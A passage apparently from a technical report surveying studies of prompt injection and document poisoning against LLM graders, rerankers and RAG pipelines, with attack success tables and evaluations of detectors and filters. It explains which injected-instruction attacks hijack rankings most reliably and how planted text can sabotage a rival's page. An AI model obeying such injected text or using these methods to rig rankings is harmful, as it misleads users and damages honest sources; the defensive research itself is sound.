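Larger models tend to resist crude keyword stuffing better, but a model's generation and family can matter more than its size. In 2024, GPT-4 gave a 3 to 26% of random strings that contained the question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released more than a year after GPT-4, gave a 3 to fewer than 1% of similar strings with the same prompt. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Newer small models don't always resist stuffing, though. Gemma-3-4B, which is more recent than either, gave most stuffed passages a 3.

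Using a larger grader doesn't protect against foreign content in a good passage. GPT-4o passed more of the mixed passages than Llama did, and Tamber and Lin take this as a sign that stronger models aren't more robust. A simpler explanation is that a better relevance grader is better at finding the answer, so it passes the passage more consistently. Llama's lower rates look more like erratic use of the top grade than better detection of the foreign sentence. When GPT-4o had written the passage in about 50 words, Llama gave 95% of the mixed versions at least a 2 but only 1% a 3. A larger grader can help with this problem only if it is also asked to look for text that doesn't belong, and even GPT-4o did that imperfectly.

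With instructions, the success rate was roughly a third to a half lower for the more expensive models in Maloyan's comparison than for the open ones, but more than four in ten of the automated attacks still worked on them. The gap between the two Gemmas was so small that a developer shouldn't expect much improvement from moving from a 4-billion-parameter model to a 27-billion-parameter one in the same family. Trying a model of the same size from a different family costs nothing extra and may help more. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

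## How a document can win when the grader compares several

A grader that compares documents reads them together, so text on a hostile page can change its verdict on the others. For example, a line on a seller's page urging AI systems to rate the page highly can also affect the verdict on the manufacturer's manual. If the grader scored each document separately, that line would be in the prompt only while the grader judged the seller's page, so it couldn't affect the manual's grade.

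Comparison is attractive because a model that scores almost every passage a 2 or a 3 may still be able to pick the better of two.

### Pairs, sets and lists

A pairwise grader reads the question and two documents and picks the more relevant one. A set of *n* documents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 search results make 190 pairs, or 380 prompts if the system shows each pair in both orders. A setwise grader picks the best document from a small group. With groups of four, each prompt eliminates three documents, so finding the best of 20 takes seven prompts, and ranking others below it takes more. A listwise grader reads a whole list and rewrites it in order of relevance, which may take only one prompt.

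All three formats rank the documents, and the system keeps a fixed number from the top. If it keeps four and the seller's page jumps from tenth place to first, the document that was fourth drops out. If the system instead grades each document separately against a pass mark, a false pass gives the writer an extra useless document but doesn't remove a useful one.

### Replacing the task or changing the criteria

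Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two kinds of injected text. Task replacement tells the grader to stop judging relevance and do a simpler task whose answer is the attacker's document. A criteria attack keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the attacker's document fits it best. Task replacement works best when the attacker knows the required format of the grader's reply. Criteria attacks don't require this knowledge, so Qian and colleagues consider them the more practical threat.

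They attribute both weaknesses to how models handle instructions. A model may fail to separate a document's text from the operator's instructions, and it may not prioritize the operator's instructions when the two conflict.

In February 2026, Yin, Wang and colleagues repeated these experiments and added more models in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*. They built 4,096 cases for each setting from passages that human assessors had graded. The grader first chose between the unaltered passages. The researchers then added the injected text to a passage it had not chosen and asked again. The attack succeeded if the grader now chose that passage or, in the listwise format, put it first.

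These are the success rates on TREC's 2019 collection:

| Grader | Task replacement, pairs | Criteria, pairs | Criteria, sets of four | Criteria, lists of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 36.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
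| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

If an attacked page won 98.2% of its comparisons with 19 other search results, it would win 18 or 19 of them and finish at or near the top of the ranking.

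Attacks succeeded slightly less often on average in four specialised collections, including biomedical research and fact-checking, than on the TREC questions. Across models, the success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97, so a grader that is easy to hijack on one subject will probably be easy to hijack on others.

### Why a larger model may be easier to hijack

Both research groups conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable. The proposed explanation is that a model has to understand the injected text and act on it, and more capable models follow instructions better. The Gemma models mostly fit this pattern. In sets of four, the success rate of criteria attacks rose from 0.4% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 4 billion and about 90% at 12 and 27 billion. Much of the increase occurs among small models, so a developer who replaces a 4-billion-parameter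 grader with a 12-billion one could make the system easier to attack.

The Qwen models fit this explanation less well. When they compared documents in pairs, the criteria attack succeeded against the 0.6-billion model in 75% of cases and against the 1.7-billion model in only 3%, yet the smaller model probably isn't better at following instructions. Its choices may simply be unstable, so that almost any added text could change them. The experiment didn't include a control test with harmless text of the same length, which would show how much of the 75% came from the instruction.

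Qwen3-1.7B is not a safe choice either. Task replacement succeeded against it almost every time, and the criteria attack, which failed when the model compared two documents, succeeded 71% of the time when it compared four. Some of these figures are also hard to reproduce. Qian and colleagues had reported that the criteria attack succeeded 27% of the time against Qwen3-8B in pairs, but Yin and colleagues found 8%. Most other results for pairs and sets matched much more closely.

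A small test by Qian and colleagues on real web pages suggests the opposite. They ran ten searches, took the top ten Google results for each, and added the injected text to the page that the model had ranked last. Averaged over 11 versions of the ranking prompt, the page moved 3.5 places with Llama-3-8B and 1.5 places with Llama-3-70B. Ten searches are too few to overturn the main result, but the test used whole web pages instead of short passages, which is closer to what many RAG systems retrieve. Yin and colleagues found that attacks tended to work less well in collections with longer documents, perhaps because the injected text was a smaller share of the model's input. That could explain why the attack was weaker on web pages, but not why it had less effect on the larger model.

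The instruction-following explanation is plausible, but both groups inferred it from model size instead of testing it directly. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways, such as how well they rank. A better test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how much they were trained to follow instructions. The size effect also isn't universal, since in Maloyan's tests of judges the expensive commercial models resisted injected instructions better than the small open ones.

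### What happens to the whole ranking

Yin and colleagues also measured the damage to complete rankings, because changing a grader's choice between two useless passages does no harm. A keyword search supplied 100 passages for each question, and a setwise grader reordered them in groups of four. The researchers then injected text into every passage that human assessors had graded 0 and ran the grader again.

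The measure was nDCG@10, which gives more credit to good passages near the top. If *gᵢ* is the human grade of the passage in place *i*, then

DCG@10 = Σ *gᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1), summed over the first ten places

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible order)

A passage graded 3 adds 3 points to the score in first place, 0.87 in tenth and nothing in eleventh. If all of the top ten passages are useless, the score is 0.

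The researchers tried both kinds of attack in two positions within the passage, which gives four variants. The table shows the average score over the four and the score under the most damaging one:

| Grader | No attack | Average under attack | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.506 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.256 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
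| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.244 | 0.160 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.234 | 0.229 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.283 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.724 | 0.161 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.285 | 0.134 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.144 | 0.074 |
| Flan-T5-Large (0.8B) | 0.660 | 0.670 | 0.655 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.691 |

Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.729 to 0.074, meaning almost everything in its top ten was useless. Even the least damaging variant cut its score to 0.297, far below that of the keyword search that had supplied the passages.

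Yin and colleagues conclude that larger models lose more under attack. For the Qwen models, this is mainly because the larger ones start with higher scores. Qwen3-32B lost 0.47 points and Qwen3-0.6B lost 0.30, but both averaged about 0.25 under attack, and the larger model was much better without one. Among the Gemma models, the larger one did end up worse, as the 12-billion-parameter model scored only 0.161 under attack and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.406.

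Gemma-3-1B's score did not drop under attack, but only because its ranking was already bad. It often failed to give a valid answer, and its score of 0.233 was less than half that of the keyword search, so the system would have done better without it. A grader that barely responds to the content of documents is hard to mislead. Flan-T5-XL's score barely dropped either, but it scored 0.695 without an attack, the same as Llama-3.1-8B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Comparing graders only by how much their scores drop under attack would make Gemma-3-1B and Flan-T5-XL look about equally good.

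These losses come from an unlikely worst case. As Yin and colleagues point out, an attacker would have to know which of the 100 passages were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. A single seller controls one page or a few, and moving one page to the top might deprive the writer of one useful document rather than all of them. The models are also old, with the newest dating from 2025, and the ranking test included no commercial model.

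### Is the T5 design safe?

The Flan-T5 models have an encoder–decoder design, in which an encoder processes the whole prompt and a separate decoder writes the answer. In the encoder, every word can affect how the model represents every other word. The other models in the table have only a decoder, which processes text from left to right. When the grader compared documents in pairs or sets of four, the attacks succeeded against the two Flan-T5 models in only about 3% of cases on average.

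Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes Flan-T5 less likely to favour whatever comes last in the prompt, and that T5's original training, which involved filling in missing stretches of text, may help it notice text that doesn't belong. They tested neither idea. Flan-T5 may instead be worse at following unfamiliar instructions. In the listwise format it failed to produce a valid ranking even without an attack, so the attack's 0% success rate there shouldn't count as resistance. If poor instruction-following is the reason, a newer encoder–decoder model with better training might be as easy to hijack as the others.

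The attacks may also have been the wrong ones for this design. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) tested a different attack on monoT5, the T5-based reranker that Gienapp and colleagues adapted for their question-specific classifiers. MonoT5 scores one document at a time, using a prompt with a fixed format and a few labels. The score is the probability that the next word will be the one that stands for "relevant". The researchers added words from this prompt format to passages, without giving the model any instruction. An attacker doesn't need to know the question or have access to the model's parameters, so one altered page could rise in the rankings for many different searches.

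With the standard version of monoT5, adding the most effective word from the model's prompt improved the rank of 78% of passages on TREC's 2019 questions, by an average of 64 places out of 1,000. The same word slightly lowered the average rank with the 3-billion-parameter version, but a word with a similar meaning raised passages by 42 places. A control word that doesn't appear in the prompt raised passages by 112 places with the smallest version, so the models must be reacting to more than the words of their own prompt.

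The damage to the top of the ranking was much smaller than these averages suggest, because passages that already ranked highly moved less. Parry and colleagues calculated a worst case in which every irrelevant passage was given the addition that helped it most. MonoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 questions fell from 0.70 to 0.67. A BERT-family reranker, which has only an encoder and no worded prompt, fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Keyword search stayed at 0.48, because the added words weren't in the questions.

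T5-based graders can be manipulated, but the known attacks harm them far less than injected instructions harm Llama-3.3-70B. But one study tested MonoT5, which grades documents separately, while the other used Flan-T5 to compare them, and neither included an attack designed specifically for a Flan-T5 model that compares documents. A developer could reasonably choose Flan-T5-XL based on its results so far, but an attacker who knew about that choice could look for a more effective attack.

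### Getting past the search step first

In all of these tests, the attacked document was already among those the grader would read. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (May 2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues dropped this assumption. They altered one product description in a collection from Amazon and ran the search again. Qwen3-8B then reordered the top ten results in the listwise format and passed five to the writer. Before the attack, the grader ranked the target product tenth, so it would not have reached the writer.

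The table shows how often it got into the top five, averaged over a keyword search and a vector search:

| Injected text | Search step skipped | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 69% | 21% |
| Text that a language model wrote and refined (three methods) | 60–66% | 43–68% |
| Text computed from the model's internals (three methods) | 5–6% | 2–5% |

The fixed instruction was a criteria attack like those Qian and colleagues had used. It was the strongest of the seven attacks when the researchers guaranteed it a place in the grader's prompt. But it made the description match the customer's query less closely, and the search step dropped about 41% of the altered descriptions before the grader saw them. Text written by a language model stayed on topic and mostly got through the search step. One method even did better in the full system because its text repeated the query, which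 helped it in the search step.

The search step therefore gives some protection against crude instructions, but little against text that a model has adapted to the query. It may protect less in other systems. In this study it passed on only ten products, so a small loss of similarity could push a description out. A system that fetches 100 candidates would probably drop fewer descriptions. The study also covered only product search and used only one model, as both grader and writer.

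### When the injected text backfires

Newer commercial models don't all respond in the same direction. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds in one prompt and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents covered the target product, and one of those four contained an injected instruction to favour it. In a further test, the same document also had persuasive but misleading promotional text. The table shows how often the product was among the top two recommendations:

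| Model | Unaltered | Instruction | Instruction and promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction made GPT-4o-mini more likely to recommend the product, and three GPT-5 models, including GPT-5.4, moved in the same direction. It made the two larger Claude models much less likely to recommend it. Larger models were therefore harder to hijack within the Claude family, the reverse of what Yin and colleagues found among open models. Paeng attributes the difference between Claude and GPT to their safety training, but the two families differ in many other ways, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of safety training.

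The altered document led the larger Claude models to give less weight to the other three documents, which were unchanged. When Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another company's product, Opus still recommended the target product in 28% of trials, based on the three remaining documents. With the altered document alongside the same three, Opus never recommended it in 50 trials.

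This could let someone sabotage a rival by planting an instruction in a page that appears to promote the rival's product. If a grader comparing documents reacted as Opus did, a planted line in a customer review of the hearing aid could make it reject the manufacturer's manual too. A developer who tests only whether injected text promotes a page wouldn't notice this false rejection.

It isn't clear how often this would happen in document grading. Paeng tested product recommendations, where a model may reasonably avoid a brand that seems to be cheating, but a relevance grader only has to say which document answers the question. The effect also varied by brand. When a document about Samsung earbuds contained instructions and promotional text, Opus recommended the earbuds 14 percentage points less often, while Sonnet recommended them 12 points more often.

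## Detecting poisoned documents and hidden instructions

A detector checks only whether someone has manipulated a document, not whether the document is relevant. It can run alongside the grader, and because the task is narrow, developers often use a much smaller model for it.

Planted falsehoods and hidden instructions require different kinds of detection. In the hearing-aid search, a poisoned document might be a well-written page that falsely claims the device runs for 40 hours, and every sentence in it could appear in an honest review. To catch the false claim, a detector needs the correct figure or some other sign that the page was planted. It can catch the seller's line urging AI systems to rate the page highly just by reading the page, because such a line doesn't belong in a product description.

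Most filters for poisoned documents look for other signs. A planted document has to be retrieved by the search step and then push the writer towards a false answer, and the text that gets it retrieved often leaves traces. Researchers usually test these filters on PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five documents for each question. The attack success rate is the share of questions to which the writer gives the planted answer. The questions mostly come from three public sets: Natural Questions (Google searches answered from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page) and MS MARCO (Bing searches answered from web pages).

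### Looking for words that don't fit

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, look for words that help a document match the question but make little sense where they stand. For each token *t*, their filter measures how much the similarity between question *q* and document *d* would change if the token's embedding *eₜ* changed slightly:

*gₜ* = ‖∇*ₑₜ* Sim(*q*, *d*)‖

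The filter keeps up to ten tokens with above-average values. It then hides them one at a time and uses BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate how probable each original token is. The document's score is the average of the five lowest probabilities, and the filter rejects the document if its score is less than a tenth of the average for documents known to be relevant. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so this check takes very little compute.

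The researchers tested 200 questions from each dataset, with Llama-2-7B writing the answers. The filter cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 3.5% on Natural Questions, from 89.5% to 7.5% on HotpotQA and from 72.5% to 4.5% on MS MARCO. With no attack, accuracy fell by three points on Natural Questions, rose by one on HotpotQA and fell by two on MS MARCO. Two other attacks, which try to make the model refuse certain questions, succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. In those tests, accuracy without an attack fell by at most six points.

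A simpler filter, which rejects documents whose wording is improbable overall, removed PoisonedRAG's documents about as well as GMTP. But it caught only 21 to 62% of the documents from an attack that used a language model to keep the wording natural. GMTP caught all of them, presumably because it focuses on the few words that contribute most to a document's match with the question. GMTP also removed some useful documents, and on MS MARCO with no attack, nDCG@10 fell from 0.171 to between 0.114 and 0.132.

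GMTP detects signs that an author tampered with a document to get it retrieved, but it doesn't check whether the document is true. Kim and colleagues say it may miss naturally written misinformation or biased news, neither of which they tested. They add that without such tampering, an author can't be sure the search step will fetch the document. In the hearing-aid search, though, a seller's page about this exact battery would probably come up anyway. The filter also needs access to the search model's internals, which a company may not have if it gets its embeddings from a commercial provider.

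### A small model as a stand-in for the writer

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, don't ask a small model whether a document is poisoned. They have it answer the question from that document alone, which gives a cheap preview of what the writer might say after reading it. Ordinary code then measures how heavily the document uses the words of the question and of that answer:

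density = (occurrences of words that match the question or the answer) / (number of different words in the document)

The filter rejects any document with a density of 0.2 or above, where density is the number of times matching words occur divided by the number of different words in the document. A page with 12 occurrences and 40 different words has a density of 0.30 and is rejected, while a review with 20 occurrences and 200 different words has a density of 0.10 and passes. Planted documents tend to score high because they have to resemble the question and push one particular answer.

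The stand-in was a Llama 3 model. When GPT-4 wrote the answers, attack success fell from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA, from 82% to 9% on MS MARCO and from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions. The remaining rates overstate the attack's effect, because GPT-4's answers matched the planted answer for 9%, 5% and 2% of questions even when the collection contained no poisoned documents. Accuracy was one to four points lower than in an unpoisoned system.

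However, the test was unusually favourable to the filter. For each question, the researchers gave the filter two poisoned and two clean documents, and the writer read two, so a perfect filter would always leave the writer the two clean ones. In an ordinary search, all the documents may be clean, in which case the filter can only do harm by rejecting some. This test doesn't show how many it would reject.

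The threshold also needs careful tuning. On MS MARCO, accuracy was 62% with a threshold of 0.1, 84% with 0.2 and 76% with 0.3. A short, legitimate text can easily exceed any of these thresholds. For example, the line "Battery life: 24 hours per charge" in a manual's specification table consists almost entirely of words from the question and the answer. Edemacu and colleagues reduced this problem with a second version, which gives the density and three other measurements to a simple trained classifier. With this version, the loss of accuracy fell below half a point on two of the three sets.

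The quality of the stand-in matters too. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 3 as the stand-in on MS MARCO, the poisoned share of what the writer read rose from 6.5% to 21.5%. A stand-in gives a useless preview if it ignores the passage it is given, as Pandey found small models often do.

### Removing documents one at a time

A poisoned document can only succeed if it changes the answer, so a system can look for it by leaving documents out. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have GPT-4o-mini answer the question from all five retrieved documents. It then answers five more times, each time without one of them. Document *i* gets the score

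*Aᵢ* = (1 − *sᵢ*) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*Hᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is the cosine similarity between the full answer and the answer without that document, and Δ*Hᵢ* is the drop in the model's uncertainty when the document is gone. The system discards the document with the highest score. If the model answers "40 hours" with the seller's page and "24 hours" without it, the page gets a high score and drops out.

On Natural Questions with 10% poisoning, this removal step cut attack success from 10.1% to zero. A search model trained to rank poisoned documents lower reduced it only to 7.2%, and adding the removal step brought it to zero. The study measures lost documents, not lost answers. With the trained search model, the share of questions with the correct document in the top five fell from 31.9% to 31.4% at 10% poisoning, and from 31.8% to 27.4% at 30%.

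Zero successes is less impressive than it sounds because the attack was weak to begin with, and each test had only 33 to 190 questions that it could have affected. With 33 questions, an attack with a true success rate of almost 9% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

The tests also used at most one poisoned document per question, whereas PoisonedRAG plants five. When several planted documents agree, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect such a group. The method may also remove the best document. If the manual is the only retrieved document that gives the battery life, removing it changes the answer the most, so the manual gets the highest score.

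### Asking a model to check for consistency

A more direct approach is to ask a language model whether a document contradicts what it learned in training. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines this with two simpler filters. One embeds the 50 retrieved documents with a second, very small model, groups them into three clusters and keeps the largest cluster. The other rejects documents whose opening words overlap too much with the question. In the third filter, GPT-3.5-turbo answers the question without using the documents, summarises each document's claim and rejects documents that strongly contradict its answer. If it is unsure, it keeps the document.

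On 100 questions from each set, TRIS cut attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. But these results come from the two simpler filters, without the language model's check. The results for each layer on Natural Questions show how little that check contributed against the basic attack:

| Layers in use | Basic attack | Attack tuned to the search model |
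|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Overlap with the question | 4% | about 71% |
| GPT-3.5 check | 68% | about 71% |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and GPT-3.5 check | 11% | 28% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Adding GPT-3.5 to the two simpler filters made the basic attack more successful. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to false rejections, because when the check discards legitimate documents, the planted ones that remain make up a larger share of the documents given to the model writing the answer.

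The check was more useful where the simple filters failed. On another set of poisoned documents, which the overlap filter almost never caught, the check cut attack success from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also helped against the attack tuned to the search model, although GMTP held that kind of attack to a 3.5% success rate on the same question set. The two studies used different search models and writers, so the comparison is rough, but a larger general model isn't always the better detector.

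Under the basic attack, the defended system correctly answered 74%, 58% and 76% of the questions in the three sets, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% for an undefended system not under attack. Some of the gap comes from attacks that still succeeded, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect on clean questions.

Checking documents against a model's memory helps little on subjects the model doesn't know. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 ten questions about events after its training, and it abstained on all ten. This was the right behaviour, since GPT-3.5 rejected none of the 50 honest documents, but it left detection entirely to the simpler filters. People often use RAG for this kind of question, such as the battery life of a new hearing aid. A smaller model, which stores fewer facts, would probably abstain more often or compare documents with a wrong answer of its own. The researchers suggest training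 a small specialised checker but haven't tested one.

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model more heavily. The model first lists the people and things each document mentions, how they are related and what the document is for. An initial filter then removes a document only if it belongs to a suspiciously tight cluster and also looks unlike ten documents that people have verified. Finally, the model checks whether each remaining document fits the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge.

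The researchers tried five models. This table gives attack success on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, in that order:

| Model | 100% poisoning, undefended | 100% poisoning, defended | 20% poisoning, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 98 / 94 / 87% | 2.3 / 2.4 / 4.5% | 21.8 / 21.8 / 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 / 88 / 88% | 10.9 / 1.8 / 0% | 18.4 / 4.0 / 9.1% |
| Mistral-12B | 98 / 91 / 89% | 3.6 / 2.5 / 0% | 4.5 / 10.2 / 9.1% |
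| GPT-4o | 82 / 68 / 64% | 2.4 / 0 / 1.8% | 5.5 / 1.0 / 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 / 85 / 82% | 8.0 / 0 / 1.8% | 5.5 / 0 / 5.5% |

At 100% poisoning, the small models did about as well as the large ones. At 20%, which is probably closer to what real systems face, average attack success was about 20% for Qwen-7B, 11% for Llama, 8% for Mistral and 3 to 4% for the two large models. Fewer planted documents may not form a tight cluster, which leaves more of the detection to the language model. These figures don't measure detection alone, because each model also wrote the answers, and GPT-4o was harder to mislead even without a defence.

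With no attack, accuracy rose by 5 to 22 points in all 15 combinations of model and question set. There were no poisoned documents to remove, so the extra steps probably improve the answers in other ways, for example by letting the model use its own knowledge when the documents are poor. Such gains would hide any accuracy lost to false rejections.

In SeCon-RAG, unlike in TRIS, the consistency check provided most of the protection. With Mistral on fully poisoned HotpotQA, removing the check raised attack success from 8% to 56%, while removing the initial filter raised it to 25%. (The main results give 3.6% instead of 8% for the complete system.) SeCon-RAG's check also compares the documents with one another, which may be why it helped more than a check against memory alone.

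### Classifiers for hidden instructions

A detector of hidden instructions only has to recognise text meant to direct the model. Many developers therefore use small classifiers that are trained on examples of harmless text and prompt injection and return a probability of injection. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in two versions, 22M and 86M, which have 71 million and 279 million parameters in total. The figures in the names presumably exclude the word embeddings.

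*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) independently tested 15 such classifiers and two prompted models on injections from three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain records that software tools return to an AI agent, such as calendar entries and product listings. The part of BIPIA that Liu used contains emails, tables and programming answers. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in the benchmark. Setting the threshold on the test data favours the detectors, because a developer would have to set it in advance.

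This table gives the share of injections caught at that threshold, along with false alarms at the default one. The ordinary texts are web pages, business emails and READMEs (the introductory pages of software projects):

| Detector | Ordinary texts flagged | Harmless τ-bench records flagged | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.3% | 0% | 61% | 61% | 32% |
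| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0% | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 67% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 11% | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18% | 0% | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.7% | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | – | 4.4% | 57% | 54% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | – | 5.4% | 55% | 78% | 8% |

A detector's performance on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance on another. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA but 2% of those in AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between scores on those two benchmarks was 0.01.

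The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside product records, PIGuard detected 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of the rest. Horizon-Labs shared no training data with the benchmarks, but its developers trained it on records like those an agent reads. Developers of RAG systems should therefore look for a detector trained on whole documents with injections inside them. The performance of the classifiers that Tamber and Lin trained to spot foreign sentences depended on training data in a similar way.

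The prompted models, at 7 and 8 billion parameters, did no better overall than Prompt Guard 2, even though they were also given the user's request. Knowing the request should help, because an instruction quoted in an article about prompt injection is harmless to someone researching the subject. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) applies this idea with a half-billion-parameter model trained to process the question and the document together.

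Harmless text can also set off these detectors. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would fail about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks even with no attacker present.

Web pages trigger fewer false alarms than tool records, at least for some detectors. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Given its overall rate of 3.8%, it must have flagged about 10% of READMEs. READMEs are full of instructions to the reader. Hearing-aid manuals are too, so they could be more likely to trigger a false alarm than a seller's advertisement.

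Other tests found similar trade-offs. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI v2 caught 8% of the injections hidden in outside content and flagged 4.2% of harmless texts. A Deepset classifier caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested three open tools on attempts to make a model reveal its own instructions. LLM Guard caught every attempt but raised the most false alarms, while Vigil missed some attempts but raised no false alarms. These attempts were user messages, so the rates may not apply to documents.

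Detectors can score much higher in their developers' own tests. According to *CourtGuard* (2025), Qualifire called its Sentinel classifier the state of the art when it released the model in June 2025. Sentinel scored 97.6% on Qualifire's benchmark, against 65.2% for ProtectAI's classifier. In Liu's test, Sentinel caught between 5% and 61% of injections, depending on the benchmark, and flagged 18% of ordinary texts at its default threshold. The measures differ, but the gap is a good reason not to choose a detector by its developer's benchmark.

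All of these tests used fixed attacks, and detection rates generally fall when authors adapt their text to the detector.

### Comparing a classifier with a large model

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, compared Prompt Guard 2 with GPT-5.5, a large commercial model prompted to estimate the probability of an attack. They also included Jev, a commercial model designed to return reliable probabilities. The test had 41,981 attacks, mostly from BIPIA, and 5,630 harmless texts. The first two columns of figures use the default threshold of 0.5:

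| Model | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 91% | 14% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 93% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Jev | 65% | 5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 13% | 8.4% |

GPT-5.5 was far better at the default threshold, but it took 3.9 seconds per text, while the larger Prompt Guard took 44 milliseconds. It gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text about 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the larger Prompt Guard. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, GPT-5.5 caught only 8% of attacks, so a larger model doesn't solve over-flagging.

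Prompt Guard looks much worse in the newer test than in Liu's, mainly because the two tests used different texts. In Liu's test, it was also weak on BIPIA, where the 86M version caught 10% of attacks. Nearly all of the harmless texts in the newer test came from a benchmark that includes some designed to be hard to classify, which would explain why Prompt Guard flagged 10% of them but almost none of Liu's ordinary texts. The 86M version was also confident when it missed attacks, giving them on average only a 1% probability of being attacks.

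The study didn't test a small prompted model, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's advantage comes from its size and how much from prompting. Prompt wording can also matter a great deal. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, four versions of one judge's prompt gave detection rates from 11% to 93% and false alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if manipulated documents are rare. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 documents, 100 are manipulated and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged documents, or about 9%, are manipulated.

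In general, if *p* is the share of manipulated documents, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 1 document in 10 were manipulated, the same detector's alarms would be right 91% of the time. Benchmarks made up mostly of attacks can therefore make alarms look more reliable than they would be where attacks are rare. In the test by Lan and colleagues, 88% of the texts were attacks, and about 98% of GPT-5.5's alarms were correct. If 1 document in 1,000 were manipulated and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.6% of its alarms would be correct.

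How much this matters depends on what the system does with an alarm. If it discards flagged documents, the detector in the example removes 95% of the manipulated ones and loses 1% of the harmless ones, which may be a good tradeoff. If people review every alarm, they have to read more than 11 flagged documents for each manipulated one they find. False alarms do even more harm if the system refuses to answer whenever it flags a document. With 20 harmless documents per question and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

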